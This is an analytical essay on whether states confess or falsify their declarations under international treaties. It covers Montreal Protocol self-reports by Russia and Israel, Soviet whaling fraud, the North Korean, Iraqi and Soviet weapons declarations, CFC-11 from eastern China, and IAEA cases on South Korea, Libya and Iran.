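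These numbers make states look less candid than they are. By July 2026, six of the countries the secretariat had flagged earlier had corrected their figures, and two more had obtained new baselines that put them within their limits. Countries that were within their limits had no breach to report, so Israel can fairly be compared only with the states that really were over theirs, and there are too few of those to calculate a meaningful rate.

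The paragraph 4 label is also an unreliable sign that a government reported itself. Victor mentions that Lithuania, Poland, Romania and others volunteered to discuss their compliance problems with the committee, which a government can do without a formal submission. A count of paragraph 4 cases can therefore miss governments that came forward. It can also include governments that never invoked the paragraph, because the committee itself applied the label to the 1995 cases.

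A government that has exceeded its limit may argue that the limit is wrong instead of admitting a breach. Developing countries' limits for HFCs, a newer family of refrigerants, depend partly on how much each country consumed in certain baseline years, and many had poor records for those years. Mali reported that its 2024 consumption was more than four times its limit, then asked to raise its baseline by 273.5 per cent. Its only supporting documents were signed declarations from importers, and the committee asked for more documentation.

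Belize, by contrast, asked for its baseline to be lowered by 67 per cent, after its officials checked old invoices and licences and found that they had used the wrong conversion factors. The change will reduce the amount the country is allowed to consume. The mistake was fairly conspicuous, because the original figure for 2021 was more than nine times the figure for either neighbouring year. Even so, Belize volunteered information against its own interest, and nobody counts this as a self-report.

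### Russia's announcement of 1995

The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to stop producing and consuming CFCs and several related chemicals by 1 January 1996. In October 1994, at the annual meeting of the parties, Russia warned that it might not be able to comply. It raised the matter again in May 1995 in a joint statement with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, and its head of government followed with an official message. Russia wanted up to five more years to comply.

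Of the five, Russia worried the other parties most. It was the region's only producer of these chemicals and the main supplier to at least 20 countries, according to *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996). It had met its targets so far, but Russian officials admitted that this was because industrial output had slumped. They argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had joined the Protocol, and that the Soviet collapse was beyond anyone's control. The first argument was weak, because Russia itself had ratified the stricter 1990 version of the treaty a month after the Soviet Union dissolved. Werksman concludes that Russia used these arguments mainly to win sympathy.

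According to Victor, the five governments had meant to put their request directly to the meeting of all the parties. The committee instead declared their statement a submission under paragraph 4, which Werksman calls a bold step. It also separated the five cases, because Poland and Bulgaria might still comply in 1996. Russia did not object to being treated as a self-reporter and sent a representative to the committee's meetings.

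The committee pointed out that nothing in the Montreal Protocol allowed a later deadline for one country. In December 1995 the parties adopted a set of conditions, recorded in UNEP's *Decision VII/18*, to which Russia strongly objected. Russia had to report its progress every year and, by the end of January 1996, provide more information about its political commitment, phase-out plan and enforcement of trade rules. It could export ozone-depleting chemicals to other industrialised parties in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, but had to ensure that nobody there resold them. The parties recommended international aid, but if questions arose about Russia's reports or actions, payment would depend on settling them with the committee.

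Russia complained that the parties had gone straight to trade restrictions without trying gentler measures first, and it demanded a vote. The chair's side prevailed without a vote, because the secretariat advised that the parties could adopt a decision "by consensus" even if one state objected. Commercial interests had also shaped the terms. Some developing countries that competed with Russia for export markets had pressed for a wider ban, so a state that confessed in the hope of leniency had given its competitors an opportunity to restrict its trade. The final wording left it unclear whether Russia could still sell to developing countries.

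The money came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that pays for environmental projects, because Russia was not eligible for the Protocol's own aid. The GEF released its grants in stages. Before approving the second stage, it asked for the committee's opinion and made payment conditional on satisfactory answers to the committee's questions. Because Russia, Belarus and Ukraine needed the committee's approval to get further funding, Victor does not consider any of the five submissions entirely voluntary.

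Russia missed the deadline, as it had predicted. In 1996 it consumed 13,955 tonnes of the banned chemicals, weighted by damage to ozone, none of it under an exemption, according to UNEP's *Decision X/26*. Its CFC consumption still fell, from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345. The parties based their finding of non-compliance on Russia's own submissions and statements, according to UNEP's *Decision VIII/25*.

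Production was the harder problem, because customers had little reason to switch as long as Russian factories sold cheap CFCs. In October 1998 ten donor countries pledged $19 million to help close the factories, on top of about $10 million from the GEF, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories*. Russia agreed to end production by 1 June 2000. But output of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from 14,196 tonnes in 1998 to 28,975 in 2000, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004). Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000, then closed CFC production on 20 December 2000, as UNEP's *Decision XIII/17* notes. Its figures for 2001 showed a complete phase-out, which the parties welcomed in UNEP's *Decision XIV/35*.

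Russia finished almost exactly five years late, so in practice it took the grace period of up to five years that the parties had refused to grant, though with conditions and outside money. The GEF spent about $52.4 million of an approved $60 million, including some $7.8 million towards closing the factories. The World Bank rated the project's outcome satisfactory and the Russian side's performance unsatisfactory. It also attributed part of the reduction to the restructuring of Russian industry, which left many large users of the chemicals no longer viable. The case is good evidence that a confession can lead to a workable settlement, but weaker evidence that the procedure itself changed Russia's behaviour, because factory owners were being paid to stop.

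Russia did volunteer some new information when it announced its difficulties more than a year before the deadline. It was still in compliance then, and its figures for 1996 would not have reached the secretariat until after the deadline. But its difficulties were hardly a secret. The committee had questioned Russia, Belarus and Ukraine about missing data two years before the joint statement, and many observers privately doubted the figures that Russia did send. Russia also could not ask for more time without admitting that it needed it. It made that admission openly, in front of other governments, so confidentiality had little to do with the best-known case of self-reporting under the Protocol.

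### Israel's report of 2025

On 30 September 2025, the last day for submitting figures for 2024, Israel reported that it had exceeded its HCFC limit. The same submission contained its HCFC figures, so anyone who compared them with the limit would have found the breach.

The other cases from that autumn give an idea of how soon the secretariat would have asked.

| State | Sent its figures | Secretariat asked about them | Explanation |
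|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 30 September 2025 | Had no need to ask | War, and no feasible alternatives for defence and health equipment |
| Zambia | 30 May 2025 | 25 July 2025 | A typing error, later corrected to double counting |
| Mali | 21 May 2025 | 29 July 2025 | Unreliable baseline figures |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 5 February 2025 | 25 July 2025 | Rebuilding after a volcanic eruption and the pandemic |
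| Tajikistan (2023 figures) | 28 October 2024 | 25 July 2025 | Changes to environmental law |
| Tajikistan (2024 figures) | 29 September 2025 | 8 October 2025 | None by the time of the meeting |

Tajikistan sent its 2024 figures one day before Israel did, and the secretariat wrote to Tajikistan nine days later. Israel's admission may therefore have brought the breach to the committee's attention only about a week early, and it was useful mainly because it explained the breach.

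Israel's government lifted the import limits for critical uses in November 2023, and must have known then that it might exceed its allowance. It could have warned the secretariat under paragraph 4, as Russia had done before its own deadline, but it waited 22 months, until its figures were due.

In November 2025 the parties adopted decisions naming Zambia, Mali, Saint Vincent and Tajikistan as non-compliant. They adopted none on Israel, which had deliberately exceeded its limit and confessed, and gave it until the end of March 2026 to submit a plan. Zambia, which had only miscounted, thus received a formal finding before Israel did. The reason was probably timing rather than Israel's confession. Late figures postponed a finding whether or not the state had confessed. The decision on Tajikistan, for example, covered only its 2023 figures because the three months for answering questions about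 2024 had not yet passed.

Israel filed its plan on 30 March 2026, a day before the deadline, and sent a representative to the committee's meeting in July. She said the emergency order had expired on 28 October 2025 and imports were again limited to 1.645 tonnes. The defence sector would retire its old HCFC cooling systems by the end of 2027 and use recycled refrigerant to maintain any it could not replace. A national fund was paying to replace old systems in government hospitals. Members asked about recycling and imported equipment. The meeting report records no challenge to Israel's claim that it had lacked alternatives.

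Its consumption for 2025 was 0.47 tonnes, even though the order had been in force for most of that year. One possible reason is that the treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a refrigerant that a country imports in one year and stores for the next counts entirely towards the first. Israel may have stocked up in 2024. Over the two years, it consumed 4.80 tonnes against a combined limit of about 3.3 tonnes.

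The committee sent a draft decision on Israel to the annual meeting of the parties in 2026. The draft states that Israel was in non-compliance in 2024, thanks it for its explanation and plan, and warns of possible trade measures if it fails to comply again. Unlike Russia, Israel received no aid for confessing. But it also gave up very little by confessing, because it had already decided to send accurate figures. Its declaration was the more consequential disclosure, and 169 other parties also sent theirs on time.

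### Other environmental committees

Several later treaties also allow a state to report itself, but governments have seldom done so. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, and its committee had an enforcement branch that could bar a country from trading emission permits. None of the branch's cases began with a self-report, and those against Greece, Canada and Ukraine began with reports by expert reviewers. A government had little reason to report itself when it faced a penalty, could expect no aid and knew that the reviewers would examine its figures anyway.

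The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people in its mostly European member states rights to environmental information and a say in decisions. Any member of the public can complain to the treaty's compliance committee. People have sent it roughly 200 complaints, while governments have brought only a handful of cases of any kind. A government that doesn't report its own breach can expect a local campaign group to complain, but few governments have reported themselves first. The committee mostly makes findings and recommendations, so a government may lose little by waiting to see whether anyone complains.

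The Basel Convention of 1989, on trade in hazardous waste, is closer to the Montreal model. A state can report itself, and the secretariat can raise a failure to submit required national reports. Developing countries can get help to comply. States have reported themselves only occasionally, and much of the work of the convention's compliance committee on individual countries concerns missing reports.

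The Paris Agreement's committee cannot punish anyone, and no state can bring a case against another. A state may refer itself, and the committee can act on its own when a country has not delivered a required document. Even without the risk of punishment, states have limited reason to refer themselves, because missing a national climate target is not in itself a breach and a referral brings no dedicated money.

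Harsh penalties may explain the lack of self-reports under Kyoto, but self-reports have also been rare under other treaties without penalties. The largest group, in 1995, came from governments that wanted more time and needed outside funding. This pattern is only plausible, because there are so few cases and the treaties differ in subject and membership as well as in procedure.

### Money, checkable figures and privacy

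The Montreal committee has long believed that privacy encourages frankness. In June 1995 an environmental group asked to attend a meeting. The committee refused, partly because an outsider's presence might make the discussion less frank, though nobody has tested whether it would.

The early record offers more evidence that pressure worked. In 16 cases up to 1995, the committee invited countries to explain why they had persistently failed to send data. Four did not cooperate. Half of those questioned brought some data to the meeting or sent it shortly before, and Victor thinks embarrassment probably helped. Mauritania held out until the committee recommended withdrawing the status that entitled it to aid and easier deadlines, then produced its figures within days.

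A recent case suggests that a promise of confidentiality may not be enough to get a state to produce evidence. Somalia asked to raise one of its baseline figures, and the committee wanted invoices or customs papers as proof. The secretariat explained how it would protect confidential information. In July 2026 Somalia replied that it was still struggling to obtain the documents because of security clearances and commercial confidentiality. Its intelligence agency keeps the records of some imported chemicals. The obstacle was within the government, where a treaty body's confidentiality rules have little influence.

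Admitting an excess under the Protocol also has mild consequences for most states, which can expect a request for a plan, a politely worded decision and possibly some aid. North Korea is the exception. It declared HCFC consumption of 57.76 tonnes for 2023 against a promised limit of 33.20, according to UNEP's *Conclusions, recommendations and draft decisions adopted by the Implementation Committee*, and the parties then suspended its trade in those chemicals. If such penalties became common, a government in the same position might declare less. The system depends on honest declarations, and it did not reveal the undeclared production of CFC-11, a banned chemical that scientists detected in the air.

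States offered privacy under these treaties have always had other reasons to be candid. Those that report themselves to the Montreal committee can keep sensitive details confidential, but they also face mild consequences, may receive money and must submit figures that would soon show they had exceeded their limits. Russia confessed openly when it needed funds, and Israel, which needed none, confessed on the day its figures were due. Isolating the effect of privacy would require comparing states with the same incentives and chance of discovery, only some of which could confess in confidence, and the environmental treaties do not allow that comparison.

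## Falsified declarations and how they were discovered

The ozone committee usually learns of an excess from a government's own accurate figures, but some governments have knowingly sent treaty bodies false ones. In several of these cases, researchers now know what the government hid, for how long, and how others found out.

### Error, omission and falsification

A declaration can be wrong because it contains a false figure or leaves something out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, therefore tests a state's declaration for both "correctness and completeness". Either error can be innocent. Zambia counted its refrigerants twice by mistake, and a government may leave out a factory it does not know exists. A declaration is falsified only if officials deliberately misstate or omit what they know to be true.

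Inspectors can show that a declaration is wrong if they have independent evidence that conflicts with it by more than measurement error and have heard the state's explanation. They also need evidence of what officials knew to show that the declaration was falsified. The best such evidence is the government's own secret records, followed by a later admission. Camouflaged buildings, or explanations that change whenever inspectors disprove them, are weaker but useful evidence, and they have mattered in the dispute over Syria's chemical weapons declaration.

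### Soviet whaling

The Soviet Union signed the 1946 whaling convention, which required members to obey the catch limits of the International Whaling Commission (IWC), spare protected species, and report the number, species, sex and length of the whales they killed. From 1948 the Soviet fleets broke most of these rules and the government reported false figures. *Too Much Is Never Enough*, by Ivashchenko and Clapham, compares the official figures with the true catches, which researchers reconstructed largely from formerly secret industry reports.

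| Soviet catch | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| All species, Antarctic, 1946–86 | 185,768 | 338,336 |
| All species, North Pacific, 1948–79 | 169,615 | 194,177 |
| Humpback whales, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right whales, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin whales, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| Sei whales, North Pacific | 11,363 | 7,698 |

Soviet fleets killed about 177,000 more whales than the government declared. They also reported catching more fin and sei whales than they actually had. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* explains such over-reporting as a way to hide the killing of species that were illegal to hunt, though Ivashchenko and Clapham are less sure of the reason.

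Soviet whalers in the North Pacific killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales but reported mostly males. These false reports led the IWC to lower the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to relieve the pressure on males. The change encouraged whalers to take more of the females they had already depleted.

Officials certainly knew about the violations. Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets, and in 1966 those with the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet recorded that 4,391 of its 6,006 whales had been caught in breach of the rules. Crews earned bonuses of 25 to 60 per cent of their salaries for meeting production targets, which planners set without regard to how many whales were left. In 1968 the fleet received two telegrams at once, one with an objection to the killing of undersized whales and the other with a suggestion to produce an extra 12,000 tonnes. The catch fell for a while,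 until the ministry told the inspectors to help meet the target.

Other countries had grounds for suspicion by the early 1960s, when three scientists assessed the Antarctic whale stocks for the IWC. Other countries' figures showed whales becoming scarcer and smaller, but the Soviet figures followed no pattern, so the scientists ignored most of them. A Soviet captain advised one of the three, Sidney Holt, not to waste too much time on the Soviet figures. Soviet fleets also returned two tracking tags that researchers had fired into humpbacks, but reported finding them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Meanwhile, shore stations in Australia and New Zealand ran out of humpbacks and closed, after two Soviet fleets had killed about 25,000 in two seasons.

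Despite this, no government formally accused the Soviet Union at the IWC. Norwegian whaling companies and officials discussed the charge in 1960 but feared that an accusation would drive the Soviet Union out of the agreement. The convention also gave members no way to report violations other than their own.

Norway first proposed international observers for whaling fleets in 1954. The Soviet Union helped delay the scheme until 1972, at one point insisting that observers on its ships come from communist countries. A secret Soviet report had estimated in 1962 that 60 per cent of the whales killed by the country's Antarctic fleets were taken illegally, and that the fleets would lose this part of their catch under international inspection. Large-scale illegal whaling ended when the observers arrived, although by then there were far fewer whales to catch. Some falsification continued because Soviet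 ships carried observers from Japan, which was buying Soviet whale meat, and some of those observers knew about illegal catches.

The Soviet Union's deception about its whaling lasted 45 years and came to light only after the country had collapsed. In November 1993 Alexei Yablokov, President Yeltsin's science adviser, told 1,500 marine mammal scientists in Texas about the illegal catches, as the foreword to *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (Berzin, 2008) recounts. Several former Soviet biologists then supplied the real catch figures. According to *Science*, one had hidden records in his potato cellar, and another had lost his job for complaining about the fake data.

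### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material on 4 May 1992. North Korean officials said they had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for even a crude bomb, from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. By July, inspectors had found results that did not match this account.

*North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes how the IAEA tested this account. Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes where technicians had handled freshly purified plutonium, and laboratories measured the americium-241 in the residue. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Purification removes americium, so the amount present indicates how long ago the plutonium was purified. After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, after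 two years about 10, and after three about 16. The samples pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The IAEA also compared the plutonium with the waste. If both had come from the same fuel rods, they should have contained the same proportion of plutonium-240. The proportions differed, which suggested that North Korea had processed other fuel too. North Korea replied that waste from a small operation in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the glove box measurements.

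These tests could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Inspectors hoped to find out from two suspected waste sites that North Korea had not declared. American satellite photographs showed that earth and landscaping now covered one of them. At the other, somebody had piled soil around the lower storey of a two-storey building. Inspectors had visited that building in September 1992, before they received the photographs, and had seen no sign of a basement. An American official said the camouflage dated from shortly before the inspections began, which makes it hard to believe that North Korea left the sites out by mistake.

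The IAEA questioned North Korea privately for about seven months, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). North Korea said the sites were military and objected to the agency's use of another country's intelligence. In February 1993 the agency's governing board demanded access to the sites. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the board found it in non-compliance for refusing access and reported it to the Security Council. The board did not find that North Korea had lied, but it said the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons.

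Albright estimated that North Korea might have separated a total of 6 to 13 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one or perhaps two bombs. The Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2005* estimated that the undeclared amount was no more than about 10 kilograms. The United States eventually accepted the uncertainty. Its 1994 agreement with North Korea froze the plutonium programme but postponed access to the waste sites for at least five years, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997). According to a later IAEA report, the agency still could not verify the declaration a decade after North Korea made it. By April 2026 North Korea had an estimated few dozen warheads, the agency's head told reporters (Euronews, 2026).

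### Iraq's biological weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its biological and other banned weapons within 15 days. It also created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify the declarations and oversee the weapons' destruction. Iraq at first denied ever having an offensive biological programme. In 1992, and again in March 1995, it admitted only to defensive research by ten people.

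UNSCOM disproved this account largely by tracing Iraq's purchases, according to *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, which the Federation of American Scientists compiled from United Nations reports. In 1988 an Iraqi agency had imported nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth media, the nutrients laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraq said the media were for hospitals, but by its own figures its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the shipment would have lasted almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for four or five years. The media also came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals normally use packs of a kilogram or less because the contents spoil soon after opening.

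Inspectors found 22 tonnes unused, and Iraq claimed that hospitals had consumed the missing 20, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. Nasir Hindawi, the former head of the programme, told CNN in 2003 that he had been ordered to describe its main factory as peaceful.

When UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its conclusions in February 1995, Iraq denied everything. It then tried to bargain, offering to resolve the biological questions once UNSCOM agreed that all the other areas were closed, according to a report to the Security Council (United Nations, 1995). On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced large quantities of two biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons. This partial confession apparently led the Security Council to postpone considering whether to lift the oil embargo, Aita (1995) reported ten days later in *Iraqi Biological Arms Program Sets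 Back Lifting of Sanctions*.

On 8 August Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes and was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan. Nine days later Iraq withdrew the declaration it had submitted that month and admitted that it had made biological weapons. It also handed over many documents from a chicken farm and blamed Kamel for hiding information, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraqi Chemical & Biological Weapons (CBW) Capabilities* lists 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads that Iraq acknowledged filling with biological agents.

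Inspectors had therefore obtained the admission of production five weeks before Kamel defected. Iraq admitted having weapons only after he left, when Saddam's government probably expected him to reveal them anyway. The main deception had lasted more than four years, and UNSCOM still could not verify Iraq's revised account in January 1999, according to United Nations (1999). Iraq said it had destroyed the weapons and the related documents itself. American search teams found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion, but by then Iraq had given other governments little reason to believe its denials.

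### Soviet germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975 without provision for routine inspections. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations about matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added past weapons programmes. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme throughout this period and did not declare it.

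American officials publicly accused the Soviet Union of cheating. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, an illustrated booklet from the 1980s, stated outright that the Soviet programme violated the convention. The Soviet government kept denying this even after Pasechnik, who had directed one of the programme's main institutes, defected.

Yeltsin banned the work in April 1992. CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention* records the headline in the newspaper Izvestiya: "This Means Work Was Under Way". According to the Russian officials' account in The Independent, the programme began in 1946, so the Soviet Union and Russia had broken the convention throughout its first 17 years. In a joint statement with the United States and Britain, reproduced by FAS, Russia said it had sent the United Nations a declaration and dissolved the defence department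 responsible for the offensive programme. It also invited foreign experts to help investigate an institute in St Petersburg.

Russia now says it has no biological weapons, but Western officials have continued to question its compliance since the declaration, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. Outsiders find it difficult to confirm that a programme has ended because many of the same laboratories and skills can serve both medicine and weapons.

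### Illegal CFC-11 production in China

National figures can also be wrong because companies deceive their own government. The Montreal Protocol required countries to end production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that global emissions had been rising for several years. Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, but without new production, emissions should have been falling.

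Rigby, Park and colleagues traced much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China in their 2019 paper, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used frequent air measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where CFC-11 levels rise sharply whenever the wind carries pollution over the station. These spikes grew after 2012, while measurements from stations outside Asia indicated falling emissions, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The researchers combined the measurements with weather data in computer models to work out where the pollution had come from.

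Researchers estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFCs a year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, an increase that accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Most of eastern China's increase came from Shandong, Hebei and neighbouring provinces, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. The sources of the rest of the global rise are harder to identify because the monitoring network has gaps, which The Conversation (2019) urged governments to fill.

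The CFC-11 emissions probably came from new production, but the measurements could not identify the industry responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. The Environmental Investigation Agency and the New York Times had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and the Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal plants. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) reports that eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019, below their level before the increase.

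This evidence concerns illegal producers. Some local officials may have known about them. The secret whaling reports show that the Soviet government knowingly sent false figures, but nobody has published evidence that China's national government did the same. China could therefore respond to the publicity by enforcing its own ban, without having to admit that it had lied. The publicity probably prompted stronger enforcement, though the inspectors had already begun closing plants.

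### Discovery and correction

Strong evidence of a false declaration did not always lead quickly to a correction.

| Case | Concealment began | Outsiders had strong evidence | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet whaling | 1948 | Early 1960s | 1993 |
| Soviet germ weapons | 1975 | 1989 | 1992, with doubts remaining |
| Iraqi germ weapons | 1991 | Early 1995 | July and August 1995, still incomplete |
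| North Korean plutonium | May 1992 | July 1992 | None a decade later |
| CFC-11 in eastern China | About 2013 | 2018 | Emissions back to earlier levels in 2019 |

Inspectors were most likely to discover a false declaration when they could compare two quantities that ought to agree, such as North Korea's plutonium and its waste, or Iraq's imports and its hospitals' needs. A government that falsifies one figure has to adjust every related figure, and it may not know what inspectors can measure. The Soviet whaling figures were inconsistent when compared in this way, but nobody had the authority to investigate further. Outsiders could measure much less of the Soviet germ programme, so they depended on a defector.

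Neither private questioning nor publicity reliably persuaded governments to correct their declarations. Private questioning and the public finding against North Korea both failed. The Soviet Union rejected both public accusations and private protests about germ weapons, and its whaling and weapons programmes became fully known only after it collapsed. Iraq offers the best evidence for persistent private questioning, but UNSCOM also had inspection rights there, and the country was under an oil embargo. Even then, Iraq admitted only part of the truth until Kamel fled.

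A promise of confidentiality would have given these governments little reason to confess. It could have reduced their embarrassment, but they mainly wanted to keep their weapons or meet their production targets, and even a private confession would have put those at risk. If they also thought discovery unlikely, they had little to lose by staying silent. Iraq could have told UNSCOM the truth in private at any time in four years of talks. Confidentiality may do more for individuals such as Pasechnik or the whaling biologists, who had information their governments wanted to hide and risked punishment for revealing it.

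### Undiscovered falsifications

Researchers can study only the falsifications that somebody has discovered, so known cases overrepresent governments that collapsed, lost wars or faced unusually thorough inspections. More successful deceptions may have lasted longer and involved governments that nobody suspects. Researchers therefore cannot say what share of false declarations inspectors catch, or treat a treaty's clean record as proof that its members are honest.

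Discovering false declarations can depend heavily on luck, as it did with Japan's whaling returns. People had long suspected that Japan's ocean-going fleets falsified their figures, but nobody could demonstrate it. According to PBS's *Study suggests Japan falsified whale hunting data during the 1960s*, Ivashchenko and Clapham found evidence only when they compared the sperm whale lengths in the Japanese returns with the true Soviet records from fleets hunting in the North Pacific at the same time. If the Soviet records had not survived, people might still have only suspicions about the Japanese figures.

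## Nuclear inspections: voluntary admissions and public findings

A few governments have told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about their own secret nuclear activities, while Iraq and North Korea hid banned work from inspectors. Libya disclosed its activities in December 2003 and South Korea in August 2004, while Iran gave a partial account in October 2003. The agency's governing board commended Libya, criticised South Korea without making a formal finding against it, and eventually reported Iran to the United Nations Security Council.

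### From a private question to the Security Council

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declare its nuclear material. In return, the agency promises in the standard agreement not to pass on what it learns to any other government, organisation or person, except that it may give necessary details to its Board of Governors and to staff who need them. When a sample or a figure does not fit a state's declaration, the agency first asks the state about it in private, which can last for years.

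Confidentiality weakens once a case reaches the Board. The Director General's reports go to the Board's 35 member countries and to the agency's other members. They are labelled "for official use only", but journalists often see them at once. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), for example, quoted a confidential report on the day the agency circulated it. The Board can also decide to publish such documents.

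The IAEA's statute lets the Board find a state in non-compliance, by a vote if necessary. The Board must then report the finding to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The agency's own penalties are limited to measures such as withdrawing technical help or suspending the state's membership rights. The Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country, though any of its five permanent members can veto them. The statute neither defines non-compliance nor sets a deadline for the report to the Council, so the Board has a lot of discretion over what counts as non-compliance and when to report it.

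### South Korea's experiments

The IAEA had suspicions about South Korea long before the government admitted anything. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), samples from shielded laboratory cells at a research reactor in Seoul revealed two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in November 1997. South Korea had declared nothing that could explain them. Because the sampling technique was fairly new, the agency waited until December 1999 to ask about the particles. South Korea did not acknowledge any work on separating plutonium.

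More samples confirmed the result in October 2003, and the agency asked again. In March 2004 South Korea admitted that scientists had carried out a plutonium separation experiment in April and May 1982. The country's official inventory for 31 May 1982 had listed the fuel they dissolved as still in the reactor.

The agency had less evidence of uranium enrichment. It asked to visit a laser research centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. In February 2004 South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access and requires a state to declare more of its research. Inspectors visited the centre in March, but South Korea would not let them take samples until it had submitted its first declaration under the protocol. In that declaration, on 23 August, it revealed that scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium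 in 2000. They had made only about 200 milligrams, with an average enrichment of about 10 per cent, but some of it reached 77 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for weapons-grade uranium.

South Korea thus confessed shortly before inspectors would be able to check, as the formal models would predict. But the government said it had discovered the laser experiments only in June 2004. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* similarly reports that the research institute hid the work from its own ministry until then, apparently because the amount was so small. If so, the new protocol may have put pressure on the scientists first, and the government took about two months to pass on what they told it.

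South Korea's admission was also incomplete. Inspectors discovered some of the uranium processing themselves. The country disclosed another enrichment experiment, from 1979 to 1981, only after the agency had read about it in public sources and asked.

The IAEA made the admission public within two weeks, while inspectors were still in the country. South Korean officials pressed the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, to leave the enrichment out of his report to the Board, according to Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009), an article very critical of the agency. He included it, with the amounts and the 77 per cent figure. But the Board did not find South Korea non-compliant or refer the case to the Security Council. Instead, it agreed on a statement by its chair, which the IAEA (2004) published in November. The chair described the failure to report as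 "of serious concern", but added that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued.

Critics saw favouritism towards an American ally. The Global Issues article quotes Albright, who had analysed North Korea's plutonium, as concluding that "someone wanted to develop a capability to make nuclear weapons." The amounts were tiny. South Korea estimated that the fuel contained 0.7 grams of plutonium, whereas the IAEA assumes a bomb needs about 8 kilograms. But the small quantities did not excuse the failures to report that ElBaradei had listed, which went back to 1982. The Board could have made a finding on the same facts. Its statement gave no reason for not doing so, though it welcomed South Korea's cooperation and corrective actions.

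### Libya's secret talks

Libya had gone much further towards a bomb than South Korea, and had obtained documents on how to design and build one. In March 2003 it approached Britain, and nine months of secret talks with British and American officials followed. In October, during the talks, Britain and the United States had a ship diverted to Italy and found that it was carrying parts to Libya for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. On 19 December Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme.

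The IAEA's promise of confidentiality played no obvious part in this. Libya first confided in two governments that, unlike the agency, could offer what it most wanted, an end to sanctions and isolation. Scholars still disagree about how much Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, was responding to the seized ship, the invasion of Iraq that March, or years of sanctions.

After the announcement, the Board treated Libya about as generously as its rules allowed. In March 2004 it found that Libya had been in non-compliance over an extended period, but asked for a report to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended Libya in the same sentence. Annan (2004) forwarded the resolution to the Council in *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General*. In reply, the UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2004) welcomed Libya's decision, encouraged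 other countries to help and imposed no penalty.

Libya's confession also helped inspectors check what Iran had told them. In a resolution on Iran that same month, the Board referred to the agency's latest report on Libya and noted that the two countries had bought much of their technology from the same foreign sources (IAEA, 2004).

The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions on Libya in 2004. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and North Korea's foreign ministry said the West had tricked Libya into disarming. Libya was years away from a usable weapon when it admitted to its programme, so keeping the programme might not have saved him. But any government thinking of making a similar admission knows that Gaddafi was later overthrown, and no treaty body can promise that better relations will last.

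### Iran's partial account and the finding of 2005

Iran began explaining itself after an exiled opposition group publicly revealed in August 2002 that the country was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In October 2003 Iran gave the IAEA a supposedly full account of its past nuclear work, but left out its work on advanced centrifuges. An Iranian official told the IAEA's Board that technical staff had thought the promise of a full account covered only less advanced centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group.

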